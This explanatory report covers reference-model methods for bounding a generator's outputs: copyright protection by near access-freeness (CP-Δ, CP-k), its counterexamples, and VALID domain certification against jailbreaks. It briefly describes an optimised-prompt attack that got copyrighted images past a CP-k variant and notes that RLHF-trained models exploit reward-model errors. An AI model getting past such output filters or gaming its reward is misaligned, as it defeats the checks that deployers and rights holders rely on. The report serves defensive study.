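# Using narrow reference models to constrain the outputs of more capable generators

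## How one model's probabilities can limit another's

A reference model is a language model whose probabilities are used to check the outputs of a more capable model, the generator. The generator has usually learned from a large part of the web and can write about nearly anything. A hospital's chatbot built on such a model can also draft a tax fraud scheme or recite a copyrighted novel if a user finds the right prompt. The reference model is narrower and often much smaller, and its developers train it only on approved material, such as medical questions and answers or books out of copyright. It would make a poor chatbot, but it only has to compute the probability that it would have produced a given text. A program then compares that probability with the generator's. Text that is likely under the generator but extremely unlikely under the reference model is suspect.

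*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) turns this comparison into a mathematical guarantee about copyrighted text. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to chatbots that should keep to one subject. Both guarantees depend on one short inequality, which requires a few definitions.

### Likelihood

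Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the prompt and the text so far. Software draws one token, appends it, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The likelihood of a whole output is the product of these next-token probabilities. For an output $y$ of $n$ tokens and a prompt $x$,

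$$p(y\mid x)=p(y_1\mid x)\;p(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdots p(y_n\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{n-1}).$$

No token's probability exceeds 1, so adding tokens to a text almost always lowers its likelihood. If every token of a reply has probability 0.1, the reply's likelihood is $10^{-10}$ after ten tokens and $10^{-100}$ after a hundred, however sensible it is. Single tokens usually have nonzero probability, but whole sequences can have probabilities that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls "astronomically small". Programs therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and a token with probability 1/8 lowers the log-likelihood by 3 bits.

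### The log-likelihood ratio and two divergences

Write $p$ for the generator and $q$ for the reference model. The log-likelihood ratio of an output is $\log_2 \frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}$. It is zero where the two models agree, and every additional bit means that the generator's probability is twice as large again relative to the reference's. (Emde and colleagues hide the prompt from the reference model, so that $q(y)$ replaces $q(y\mid x)$. The arithmetic stays the same.)

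Suppose that a pharmacy's chatbot has only four possible answers to some hostile prompt:

| Answer | Generator | Reference | Ratio | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much to take | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 bit |
| How to store it | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1 bit |
| "Ask a pharmacist" | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Tax advice | 1/2 | 1/8 | 4 | 2 bits |

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the last column, weighted by the generator's probabilities: $\frac14(-1)+\frac18(-1)+\frac18(0)+\frac12(2)=0.625$ bits. Maximum divergence is the largest entry in the column, 2 bits. Neither measure is symmetric, so swapping the two models gives different numbers.

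The KL divergence, which is an average, never exceeds the maximum divergence. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves this for a whole family of measures that includes both. The KL divergence can also be far smaller. Suppose the generator gives a forbidden answer with probability one in a thousand, the reference gives it with probability one in a billion, and the two models otherwise agree as closely as they can. The maximum divergence is then about 20 bits, but the KL divergence is under 0.02 bits because the forbidden answer is too rare to affect the average much. For anyone worried about rare disasters, this is the main reason to prefer the maximum divergence, although it is harder to keep small.

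Log-likelihood ratios grow with length too. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with a generator that gives each token probability 0.1, while the reference gives each token 0.05 on in-domain text (the kind the deployer wants) and 0.01 on out-of-domain text. The log ratio is then 1 bit per token for in-domain text and about 3.3 bits for out-of-domain text, so an in-domain reply of 40 tokens totals 40 bits, while an out-of-domain reply of 10 tokens totals only about 33. A fixed limit between those totals would refuse the in-domain reply and allow the other, so some methods set the limit per token.

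### The event bound

Suppose that the maximum divergence between generator and reference, for some prompt, is at most $k$ bits. Then for every single output $y$,

$$p(y\mid x)\le 2^{k}\,q(y\mid x).$$

Take any set $E$ of outputs, for instance all those that give tax advice. The probability that the generator produces something in $E$ is the sum of its probabilities for the members of $E$. Adding up the inequality over those members gives

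$$p(E\mid x)=\sum_{y\in E}p(y\mid x)\;\le\;2^{k}\sum_{y\in E}q(y\mid x)=2^{k}\,q(E\mid x).$$

This completes the proof, which Vyas and colleagues give in two lines. The inequality holds without anyone listing the members of $E$ or building a classifier to recognise them. It also holds after later processing, because applying the same processing to both models' outputs, such as shortening or translating them, cannot increase the maximum divergence between them. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the maximum divergence equals the logarithm of the largest ratio $p(E)/q(E)$ over all sets, so no smaller $k$ would cover every set. In the pharmacy example, the limit for tax advice is $4\times\frac18=\frac12$, which equals the generator's own probability.

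A limit on KL divergence gives a weaker guarantee. Vyas and colleagues prove a similar bound for it, but only by assuming that the log-likelihood ratio stays within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its average, except with some probability $\delta$. If the KL divergence is at most $k$, the bound becomes $2^{(1+\varepsilon)k}\,q(E\mid x)+\delta$. The added $\delta$ does not shrink when the reference model gets safer, so the bound still allows the one-in-a-thousand answer from the earlier example.

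The strength of this bound depends on $q(E\mid x)$, the probability that the reference model produces something in $E$. A limit of 20 bits lets the generator make $E$ up to about a million times as likely as the reference does. If the reference's probability is $10^{-12}$, the generator's is at most about $10^{-6}$. If the reference's probability is $10^{-3}$, the bound is about a thousand, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The inequality therefore guarantees only as much safety as the reference model has, less $k$ bits.

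There is good reason to expect the reference to give copied text a probability low enough to keep the generator's probability low too, even after the allowance. A model that never saw a novel could reproduce a page of it only by accident, and Vyas and colleagues expect the probability of doing so to fall exponentially with the length of the passage. If the reference assigns a 100-token passage an average of 3 bits per token, the passage has likelihood $2^{-300}$. With an allowance of 1 bit per token, the generator's probability is still at most $2^{-200}$. If the reference assigns the passage only 1 bit per token, the same allowance raises the limit to 1, which gives no protection.

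The argument doesn't cover prompts that contain the passage and ask for it to be repeated, because even a reference model that was never trained on the passage will then copy it. Vyas and colleagues accept this outcome and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor. A company that does not want its chatbot to repeat abuse typed in by a user would not accept it. Harmful content is also harder to reason about than copied wording, because the same instructions have an enormous number of paraphrases whose small probabilities add up. For example, $2^{290}$ paraphrases with probability $2^{-300}$ each have a total probability of about one in a thousand. Nobody can compute that sum for a real category of harmful text, so Emde and colleagues certify single outputs and test samples of them.

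### Why a ratio, and not the reference's likelihood alone

A simpler rule would ignore the generator's probability and refuse any text with a low likelihood under the reference model. This rule fails because longer texts have lower likelihoods, so a good long answer scores below a bad short one. Researchers in a neighbouring field found that the rule also has problems unrelated to length, some years before anyone applied ratios to chatbots.

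That field is out-of-distribution detection, the problem of noticing when an input is unlike a model's training data. Christopher Bishop suggested in 1994 that one could model the training data and flag inputs to which the model assigns low probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), using image models that compute likelihoods. They trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on pictures of house numbers. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs took 3.464 bits per dimension (per colour value of a pixel) and the house numbers took 2.389, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the house numbers took about 3,300 fewer bits, although they were unlike anything in the training set. A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten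 digits a higher likelihood, at 1.833 bits per dimension against 2.958 for clothing. Two other types of image model behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give the CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood. Later work, including *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), links the failure to unfamiliar data that is in some sense simpler than the training data.

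Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) identified a cause of this problem and a partial remedy in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In bacterial DNA, likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which does little to identify the bacterium. In the clothing images, it depended heavily on the share of black background pixels. So they trained a second model on copies of the data in which they had randomly changed some of the letters or pixels, typically 10 to 20 per cent. This background model learns these crude statistics and little else. Dividing the first model's likelihood by the second's cancels the part that both capture and leaves what distinguishes the training data.

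They measured the gain by AUROC, the chance that a random familiar example scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC rose from 0.091 to 0.996 for clothing against digits, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for photographs against house numbers. For DNA it rose only from 0.626 to 0.755, which still leaves many errors. Bacteria closely related to the known ones were the hardest to pick out. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that the method does not fully solve the problem, since someone must first identify the background statistics and train a model of them.

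Large language models removed much of that labour, because a general pretrained model can stand in for the background. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, divided the likelihood under such a model by the likelihood under a copy fine-tuned on the wanted domain. With newsgroup posts as the domain and sentences from film reviews as the intruders, likelihood alone reached an AUROC of 0.008 with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. That is an almost perfectly reversed ranking, and the main reason was that the film sentences were much shorter. The ratio scored 1.000. (Ren and colleagues put the familiar model on top of the fraction, so that a high value meant familiar. Zhang and colleagues put the general model on top, as the methods in this report do with the generator, and there a high value is the warning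 sign.)

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that when data come from one of two known distributions and the acceptable rate of false alarms is fixed, no test catches more true cases than a threshold on the likelihood ratio. This is a theoretical reason to expect that comparing two models' likelihoods will work better than using one alone. Zhang and colleagues point out that using one model's likelihood alone amounts to assuming that unfamiliar text is uniformly random, with every string of characters equally likely. In practice, unfamiliar text is mostly ordinary language about other subjects. However, the theorem applies to known distributions, which trained models only approximate. It also concerns which of two sources a text probably came from, which is not quite the same as whether the text is harmful.

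The ratio sometimes does worse than likelihood alone. On spam in text messages, Zhang and colleagues got 0.960 from likelihood and 0.866 from the ratio, using models trained without spam. Spammers misspell words on purpose, so their messages are improbable under both models and the ratio is unremarkable. This is a real weakness in a spam filter, because the messages come from outside. It matters much less when the generator itself produces the text. If an output passes the check because the generator gave it a tiny probability, the generator will hardly ever produce it.

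### Where the reference model can act

A reference model can be used to limit which complete outputs a user sees. The generator writes a complete reply, a program computes the log-likelihood ratio, and the user sees the reply only if the ratio is at or below a threshold $k$. Otherwise the program draws another reply or, after enough failures, returns none. VALID, the method of Emde and colleagues, works this way. Redrawing raises the ratios of the replies that pass. In the pharmacy example, a threshold of 1 bit blocks the tax advice, which held half of the generator's probability. The three remaining answers become twice as likely as before, so each of their log-likelihood ratios goes up by 1 bit. The more a filter rejects, the further the finished system's maximum divergence can exceed the threshold.

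A reference model can also constrain each token before it is sampled. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a method with an allowance of $k$ per token and a total budget of $K = kT_{\max}$ for replies of up to $T_{\max}$ tokens. The token-level log-likelihood ratios add up to the log-likelihood ratio of the whole reply, so if the sum can never exceed $K$, the event bound holds with $K$ in place of $k$. An allowance of half a bit per token over 200 tokens gives a budget of 100 bits, so the bound is useful only if the reference is correspondingly unlikely to write anything bad. Contrastive decoding also adjusts each token, but it steers away from the weaker model and sets no such budget.

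The most widespread use comes earlier, during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to earn high scores from a second model that predicts human preferences. Because a model trained on the score alone may exploit errors in the scoring, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, they subtract a penalty:

$$\text{expected reward}\;-\;\beta\cdot\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{reference}).$$

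The reference here is usually an earlier version of the same model, not a narrow model, and a larger $\beta$ holds the new model closer to it. In theory, the best solution multiplies the reference's probability for each response by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If rewards span a range of width $R$, no response's probability can then rise by more than a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$, which would limit the maximum divergence. In practice, training samples responses and updates the model step by step instead of computing that solution. It penalizes only the average divergence, so the probability of a rare response can move far from the reference's with little penalty. After training, the model's responses are no longer compared with the reference.

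## Copyright protection by rejection sampling: near access-freeness

The rule of drawing a complete reply and keeping it only if its log-likelihood ratio is small comes from work on copyright. Emde and colleagues adapted it from Vyas and colleagues, who wanted to stop a generator from reproducing works in its training data without removing those works. *Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Barak, 2023), a blog post on the same research, shows GPT-3 continuing the first page of the first Harry Potter novel when given only the opening sentence. A programmer who pastes generated code into a product cannot easily tell whether the model copied it.

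To prove infringement under American law, a copyright holder must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the defendant's work is substantially similar to it. Two poets who independently write the same poem have not infringed each other's copyright. Substantial similarity is hard to express in a program, because a court may find it between two pictures that differ in nearly every pixel. Vyas and colleagues leave it undefined. They compare the generator with a model that had no access to the work, and limit how much more probable any output can be under the generator than under that model.

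### The definition

For each copyrighted work $C$ in the training data, let $\mathrm{safe}_C$ be a model trained without access to $C$. This "safe" model is the reference model for that work. A generator $p$ is $k$-near access-free, or $k$-NAF, if for every prompt $x$ and every work $C$

$$\Delta\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\mathrm{safe}_C(\cdot\mid x)\big)\le k,$$

where $\Delta$ is either the maximum divergence or the KL divergence. With the maximum divergence, the event bound applies: the generator's probability of producing something substantially similar to $C$ is at most $2^k$ times the safe model's. Often the limit differs from prompt to prompt, and Vyas and colleagues then write it as $k_x$. A model can have a finite $k_x$ for every prompt without having any useful $k$ that covers them all.

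Whoever applies the definition must choose the acceptable number of bits, since a poem and a photograph contain different amounts of protected expression. They must also decide what counts as one work. Vyas and colleagues choose a single piece, such as one painting, because copyright does not protect an artist's style. The choice is less obvious for a series of novels, and Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) ask in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* whether the unit should be the series, a volume or a chapter.

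### Two reference models from one split

Training a separate safe model for each work, by deleting that work and retraining, is infeasible for a large collection, so Vyas and colleagues train only two models. They remove duplicates, divide the data into two halves, and train $q_1$ on one half and $q_2$ on the other. If a work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half was trained without it. A generator that stays close to both models is therefore close to a safe model for every work. The method doesn't require a list of the copyrighted works or a record of which half each one is in. Training both models takes roughly as much compute as training one model of the same size on all the data.

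The argument requires each work to appear in only one item of the data. If a work can appear in up to $m$ items, the data must be split into $m+1$ parts so that at least one part lacks the work. Each model then learns from a smaller share of the data. A poem quoted on 10,000 web pages could need 10,001 parts. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping related items before the split, for example by author, though they accept that the grouping will be approximate. Chen and colleagues are more doubtful, because excerpts, quotations and fan fiction are so common online that nobody can isolate every derivative of a work.

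### CP-Δ: combining the two models

The first algorithm, CP-Δ (CP stands for copy protection), builds a generator out of $q_1$ and $q_2$ alone. It gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\min\{q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x)\}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \min\{q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x)\}.$$

A text that only one model has memorised is likely under that model and extremely unlikely under the other, so the minimum of the two probabilities is extremely low. The guarantee holds because this minimum never exceeds either model's probability, so $p(y\mid x)\le q_i(y\mid x)/Z(x)$ for both models, and the maximum divergence from each is at most $\log_2(1/Z(x))$.

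The quantity $Z(x)$ measures how much the two distributions overlap. It equals 1 minus their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of outputs. An overlap of one half gives a guarantee of 1 bit, and an overlap of one tenth gives 3.3 bits. A second version, for KL divergence, replaces the minimum with the geometric mean $\sqrt{q_1q_2}$. $Z(x)$ is then the sum of the geometric means, and the guarantee is $2\log_2(1/Z(x))$.

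Vyas and colleagues illustrate this with two copyrighted texts, $C_1$ and $C_2$, one in each half of the data. Each model reproduces the text from its half with probability 1/2 and otherwise samples from a distribution $q$ that both have learned. For simplicity, the example assumes that $q$ never produces either text.

| Output | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | Minimum | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
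| $C_2$ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Any other $y$ | $q(y)/2$ | $q(y)/2$ | $q(y)/2$ | $q(y)$ |

The combined model never recites, although each of the two original models does so half the time. Here $Z=\frac12$, so the guarantee is 1 bit. This is exact because every ordinary output is twice as likely as under either original model. The geometric mean produces the same combined model, but its formula only bounds the KL divergence at 2 bits, while the true value is 1 bit.

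CP-Δ also limits the loss of quality. With the minimum, the total variation distance between the combined model and either original is at most the distance between the two originals. If that distance is 0.01 and comes entirely from recitation, the combined model differs from each original by about 1 per cent, but it is about as unlikely to recite the text as a model that never saw it.

### CP-k: filtering a stronger model

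CP-Δ is impractical for text because nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible output. CP-Δ also makes no use of a generator trained on all the data, which is probably the best model available. The second algorithm, CP-k, works with any generator $p$. It draws complete outputs from $p$ until it finds an output $y$ whose log-likelihood ratio against every reference model $q$ is at most $k$.

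Let $\nu$ be the acceptance rate, the probability that a single draw passes for the prompt in question. The chance that one draw produces a particular $y$ and passes is at most $2^k q(y\mid x)$, since any $y$ with a higher probability fails the test. Repeating until something passes divides the probability of every passing output by $\nu$. The finished model $p_k$ therefore satisfies

$$p_k(y\mid x)\le \frac{2^k}{\nu}\,q(y\mid x)=2^{\,k+\log_2(1/\nu)}\,q(y\mid x).$$

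So the guarantee is $k+\log_2(1/\nu)$ bits, where $\nu$ is the acceptance rate. The total variation distance between $p_k$ and the original generator is at most $1-\nu$, and the program needs $1/\nu$ draws on average.

In the example of the two memorised texts, suppose a generator trained on all the data recites each text a quarter of the time and otherwise draws from $q$. Both texts fail at any threshold, because $C_1$ is impossible under $q_2$ and $C_2$ under $q_1$. Every other output has a ratio of 0. With $k=0$, half the draws pass, the finished model is $q$, and the guarantee is again 1 bit.

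Lowering the threshold $k$ can worsen the guarantee. For example, if lowering $k$ from 3 bits to 1 cuts the acceptance rate from 80 per cent to 10, the guarantee worsens from 3.3 bits to 4.3. Chen and colleagues saw the effect of the second term when they tested CP-k on a small next-word model trained on posts from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. At a threshold of 1.0, most of the limits on individual prompts were still above 1.0. The underlying obstacle is that the reference models disagree, and changing the threshold cannot remove that disagreement.

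Vyas and colleagues suggest setting $k$ at the median of the ratios. Half the draws then pass, so the program needs two draws on average, and the guarantee is $k+1$ bits. However, the finished model may differ from the original by a total variation distance of up to one half. Computing the median separately for each prompt has a more serious weakness. If some prompt makes the generator recite a text nine times in ten, the ratio of the recited text is the median, so the threshold rises to that ratio and the recitation passes. The guarantee still holds, but $k$ is then so large that it gives no protection.

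CP-k has a sharp cutoff: an output just over the threshold never appears, while one just under it always passes. Smooth-CP-k replaces the cutoff with a probability. It accepts a drawn output with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\;\min_q \frac{2^k q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}\right\},$$

so an output that exceeds the limit by one bit passes half the time. The guarantee has the same form, but Vyas and colleagues can prove a better acceptance rate. Let $d$ be the total amount by which the generator's probabilities exceed the smallest reference probability for each output. Smooth-CP-k accepts at least $1-d$ of draws at any $k\ge 0$. For CP-k, they prove a rate of $(1-d)/(1+d)$, and only when $k$ is at least $\log_2\frac{2}{1-d}$. With $d=\frac12$, the smooth version can promise 1 bit. CP-k needs a threshold of 2 bits and may accept only a third of draws, which makes its guarantee about 3.6 bits.

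The smooth version also avoids computing $Z(x)$, which requires summing over all outputs. With $q_1$ as the generator and $k=0$, it samples from exactly the distribution that CP-Δ defines. If the reference models have no outputs in common, no model is near access-free for any finite $k$, so no algorithm can produce one.

### The image and language experiments

Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. To stand in for copyrighted works, they added many copies of two other images to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. These copies made up about 2 per cent of the training data. The researchers split the data into two halves, with all copies of one image in the first half and all copies of the other in the second. The model trained on all the data reproduced both images, and each model trained on one half reproduced the added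 image in that half.

With $k=500$, the filter rejected 3.5 per cent of the full model's images. None of 2,000 images sampled from the filtered model was a copy, judged by eye and by pixel distance. The copies' ratios formed a cluster separate from all the others, so the threshold removed only the copies.

The formal guarantee was just over 500 bits, which allows the filtered model to be more than $10^{150}$ times as likely as a safe model to produce a given image. Vyas and colleagues argue that even this may be enough. Good models of CIFAR-10 need about 2.5 bits for each of an image's 3,072 colour values, or 7,680 bits in all. A safe model would then produce any particular image with probability around $2^{-7680}$, and the filtered model with probability below $2^{-7000}$. But that calculation covers only exact copies, and the small probabilities of near-copies add up, as those of paraphrases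 do. The experiment is better evidence that the ratio can separate memorised images from new ones than that the guarantee is strong.

For text, they trained one pair of models with 125 million parameters and another with 350 million, with the two models in each pair trained on separate parts of C4, a large collection of web pages. They then applied CP-Δ to each next-token distribution, where the sum $Z$ is easy to compute. The combined models predicted text slightly better than the originals. For the larger pair, the cross-entropy loss (the average penalty for poor predictions; lower is better) fell from 3.2 to 3.16 with the minimum and to 3.13 with the geometric mean. This is not very surprising, because averaging two models often improves predictions.

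Under the maximum divergence, the limit averaged 0.228 per token for the larger pair, or 7 per cent of the entropy (the model's average uncertainty about the next token). For the smaller pair it was 13 per cent. If a safe model is about as uncertain about a protected passage as about ordinary text, and the limits stay near their average, the probability of copying falls exponentially with the length of the passage. Vyas and colleagues admit that neither assumption holds strictly. They did not measure copying in this experiment or run CP-k on whole texts.

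Later tests did measure copying. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on medical abstracts, with 600 of the samples repeated 40 times, and prompted it with the first ten tokens of those samples. Applying CP-Δ token by token made the continuations less similar to the training text. However, the estimated divergence over a whole output grew roughly in proportion to the output's length, as expected when the method allows some divergence at each token.

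Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, set a much harder test. They fine-tuned pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on 3,000 examples each for 50 passes through the data, so that the models memorised nearly everything. They then prompted the models with the openings of training examples and measured the length of the exact matches, averaged over the worst 5 per cent of cases. For abstracts of mathematics papers, the unprotected models copied about 1,400 and 1,570 characters. Token-by-token CP-Δ, in its geometric-mean version, cut this to 342 and 163. It did very well on stories, where the matches were 37 and 31 characters long, not much longer than those of a model that had never seen the text. It largely failed on Python code, where the matches were about 280 characters long and a plagiarism detector gave the outputs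 scores of 0.99 and 1.00 out of 1.

The failure comes from rescaling at every token. Suppose that only two tokens are possible at some point in a memorised passage. The model that memorised it gives the next token of the passage probability 0.999, and the other model gives it 0.1. The geometric means for the two tokens are about 0.316 and 0.030, and after rescaling the memorised token has probability 0.91. Over a passage of 100 such tokens, the second model's likelihood is $10^{-100}$, so the geometric mean for the whole passage would be around $10^{-50}$, negligible next to any output that both models find plausible. Token by token, that evidence never accumulates, because each rescaling starts afresh. (Abad and colleagues propose a method, CP-Fuse, that does take the earlier tokens into account.)

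### How a near access-free model can still copy

Rescaling can cause the same failure for complete outputs. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) uses an observation by Thomas Steinke to prove that CP-Δ can return training data word for word. The proof starts from an artificial training method that stores each work in a lookup table under a description of its ideas. If a prompt matches a description, the trained model returns the stored work. For all other prompts, it behaves like an ordinary language model and gives every possible output at least a tiny probability.

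Suppose we split the data and apply CP-Δ. Let $C$ be a work in the first half whose ideas match those of no other work in the data, and let the prompt describe those ideas. The first model returns $C$ with certainty, so it gives every other output probability 0. The second model gives $C$ a probability of, say, $2^{-300}$. The minimum of the two models' probabilities is $2^{-300}$ for $C$ and 0 for every other output, so after rescaling, $C$ has probability 1.

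This does not contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues. The overlap $Z(x)$ is $2^{-300}$, so the guarantee for this prompt is 300 bits, and the resulting bound on the output's probability is $2^{300}\times2^{-300}=1$, which rules nothing out. But the user did nothing wrong, because copyright doesn't protect ideas and the prompt contained none of the author's wording. Cohen imagines a one-sentence summary of the themes of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* that makes the model recite the book. On such a prompt, CP-k may instead reject every draw and never finish, so a practical version needs a limit on the number of tries.

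Cohen's second proof shows that requiring a small $k$ for every prompt doesn't solve the problem either. The reference model in the proof ignores its prompt and tosses a fair coin, so it copies nobody. The generator answers the prompt "$j$" with the $j$th binary digit of its training data. It gives the correct digit probability 1 and the coin gives it $\frac12$, so the maximum divergence is exactly 1 bit for every prompt. A user who asks for each digit in turn recovers all the training data. If $k$ is below 1, the generator can bias the coin slightly towards the right digit, and the user can repeat each question and take the majority answer. The guarantee limits what one answer can reveal, but the total revealed can grow with the number of answers.

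Cohen calls a training method tainted if a single fixed procedure, given only the ideas of a work, can extract training text from the model with probability above 0.99, whatever the training data. Because the same procedure must work for any training data, it cannot contain the texts itself, so a user who follows it cannot be to blame for the copying. Both constructions are tainted, yet each satisfies a version of near access-freeness. Cohen therefore rejects near access-freeness as a definition of copyright protection.

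No company would train a model as a lookup table, so the proofs are a poor guide to how often real systems fail, but there is some evidence that they do. Cohen discusses an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on text-to-image models protected by a variant of CP-k. When the prompt was the target image's original caption, a single draw infringed 0.40 per cent of the time. Prompts optimised using the model's internals raised this to 8.52 per cent, and repeated draws raised both figures. The variant fixed the share of outputs to accept instead of fixing $k$, so the original guarantee does not apply directly, and the variant shares the weakness of the median threshold. Cohen suspects that the attack works for the same reason as in the lookup table, which is that the model reproduces the image often enough for it to pass the filter.

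### The clean-room alternative

Cohen's replacement borrows from the "clean room" of reverse engineering, in which a team builds a product from a specification without seeing the original. It compares a user working with the real model, trained on the full data, to the same user in an imaginary clean room, where the model is trained without any item derived from a particular copyrighted work.

A user is $\beta$-blameless if, whichever work is missing from the data, the user has at most a $\beta$ chance in the clean room of producing something substantially similar to that work or to any other protected work absent from the data. Someone who pastes a novel into the prompt and asks for it back fails this test. A training method is $(\kappa,\beta)$-clean if every $\beta$-blameless user has at most a $\kappa$ chance of copying any protected work in the real situation. The definition applies to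 the user's final output after any number of prompts, so recovering a text digit by digit counts as copying. Under mild assumptions, no tainted method can satisfy this definition.

Cohen proves that differential privacy can achieve this. A training method is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if adding or removing one item of data multiplies the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small extra term $\delta$. This limit applies to the trained model itself, so it also applies to everything a user can extract from the model with any number of prompts. Near access-freeness does not limit the model itself, and Vyas and colleagues point out that their finished model may contain its entire training data as long as it does not output it.

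The theorem also requires "golden" data, in which at most one item derives from any copyrighted work. If $N$ protected works have left a trace in the data, the user's risk is at most

$$\kappa=(e^{\varepsilon}N+1)\beta+N\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon=5$, 20,000 works and a negligible $\delta$, a user whose clean-room risk is one in a billion has a real risk of at most about 0.3 per cent. At one in a million, the limit exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. Cohen conjectures that a careful user can achieve a $\beta$ somewhere between those two values, but nobody, including the user, can check it. Using golden data to train a large model from scratch is also infeasible, though it may be feasible for fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items. Private training has its own drawback, which Chen and colleagues found significant when they used the method to obtain near access-freeness.

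The legal objections apply to both definitions. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) argues that such criteria are too broad because they restrict the influence of material that anyone may use, such as ideas and works out of copyright. It also argues that they are too narrow because they can miss protected wording that reaches the model through another document that quotes it. Cohen takes the second fault more seriously, because a sufficient condition can be too strict but not too lenient. Golden data is meant to address this fault. Vyas and colleagues' suggestion to train the safe model on a small, carefully checked set of licensed material has the same fault. A licensed parody may contain wording from the original, and a model that learns from it could reproduce that wording without a licence.

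Near access-freeness also rests on an uncertain reading of the law. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, object that it is no defence to say one would have produced the same text without access to the plaintiff's copy. Cohen agrees that this defence would fail, because a company that trained its model on a work did have access to it. Any legal value of near access-freeness must come from making similar outputs rare.

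The original guarantee still does that in a limited but common case, for a single prompt written independently of the training data, when $k_x$ is small and the reference model really lacks the work. Cohen accepts that it may give useful protection in many natural settings, but an outsider would have difficulty confirming this. Saha, Huang and colleagues extend Cohen's counterexamples in *The Access–Similarity Lens* and complain that a provider could falsify its claimed level of protection. They propose tests that a copyright holder could run on the model itself, trying to detect whether it trained on a work and to reconstruct the work from it. The operator of CP-k can check the protection more easily, because it knows $k$ and can estimate $\nu$ for any prompt by counting rejections. A prompt that causes thousands of rejections in a row has a weak guarantee, and the operator can decline to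 answer it.

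## Domain certification with a small guide model

The guarantee of CP-k weakens on prompts where the program rejects almost every draw, and an attacker can search for such prompts. A company that wants its chatbot to stay on one subject needs a limit that holds whatever the user types. Emde and colleagues obtain one with VALID (Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal), which changes CP-k in three ways. The reference model, which they call the guide, does not receive the prompt. The threshold grows with the length of the reply, and the program stops after a fixed number of tries.

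### The accept-or-reject loop

The developers train the guide from scratch on text from the wanted domain. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the generator's likelihood for a reply $y$ to the prompt $x$, let $G(y)$ be the guide's likelihood for the same reply without the prompt, and let $N$ be the number of tokens in the reply. For each prompt, a program follows these steps:

1. Draw a complete reply $y$ from the generator.
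2. Compute the log-likelihood ratio $\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{G(y)}$.
3. If the ratio is at most $kN$, show the reply to the user and stop.
4. Otherwise discard the reply and return to step 1. After $T$ failed tries, abstain.

The test in step 3 is the same as requiring an average ratio of at most $k$ per token.

Call the finished system $M$. For every prompt $x$ and every reply $y$,

$$M(y\mid x)\;\le\;2^{kN}\cdot T\cdot G(y).$$

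The proof has two cases. If the ratio of $y$ on this prompt exceeds $kN$, the program never returns $y$, so $M(y\mid x)=0$. If the ratio is within the limit, then $p(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN}G(y)$. The program must draw $y$ to return it, so it returns $y$ on any given try with probability at most $p(y\mid x)$. There are at most $T$ tries, so $M(y\mid x)\le T\cdot 2^{kN}G(y)$.

The right-hand side does not depend on the prompt, so developers can compute the limit for any string in advance by running the guide on it once. No jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) can make the model exceed that limit.

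The factor $T$, the number of tries, replaces CP-k's $1/\nu$, where $\nu$ is the acceptance rate. If some prompt makes the program reject 999 draws in 1,000, CP-k loses about 10 bits of its guarantee. VALID with five tries loses at most $\log_2 5\approx2.3$ bits, and nearly always abstains on that prompt. In general, if VALID rejects a single draw with probability $\phi$, it abstains with probability $\phi^T$. Every reply that can pass becomes $1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{T-1}$ times as likely as under the generator, which is also the average number of draws. With $\phi=\frac12$ and five tries, VALID abstains about 3 per cent of the time and needs 1.94 draws on average.

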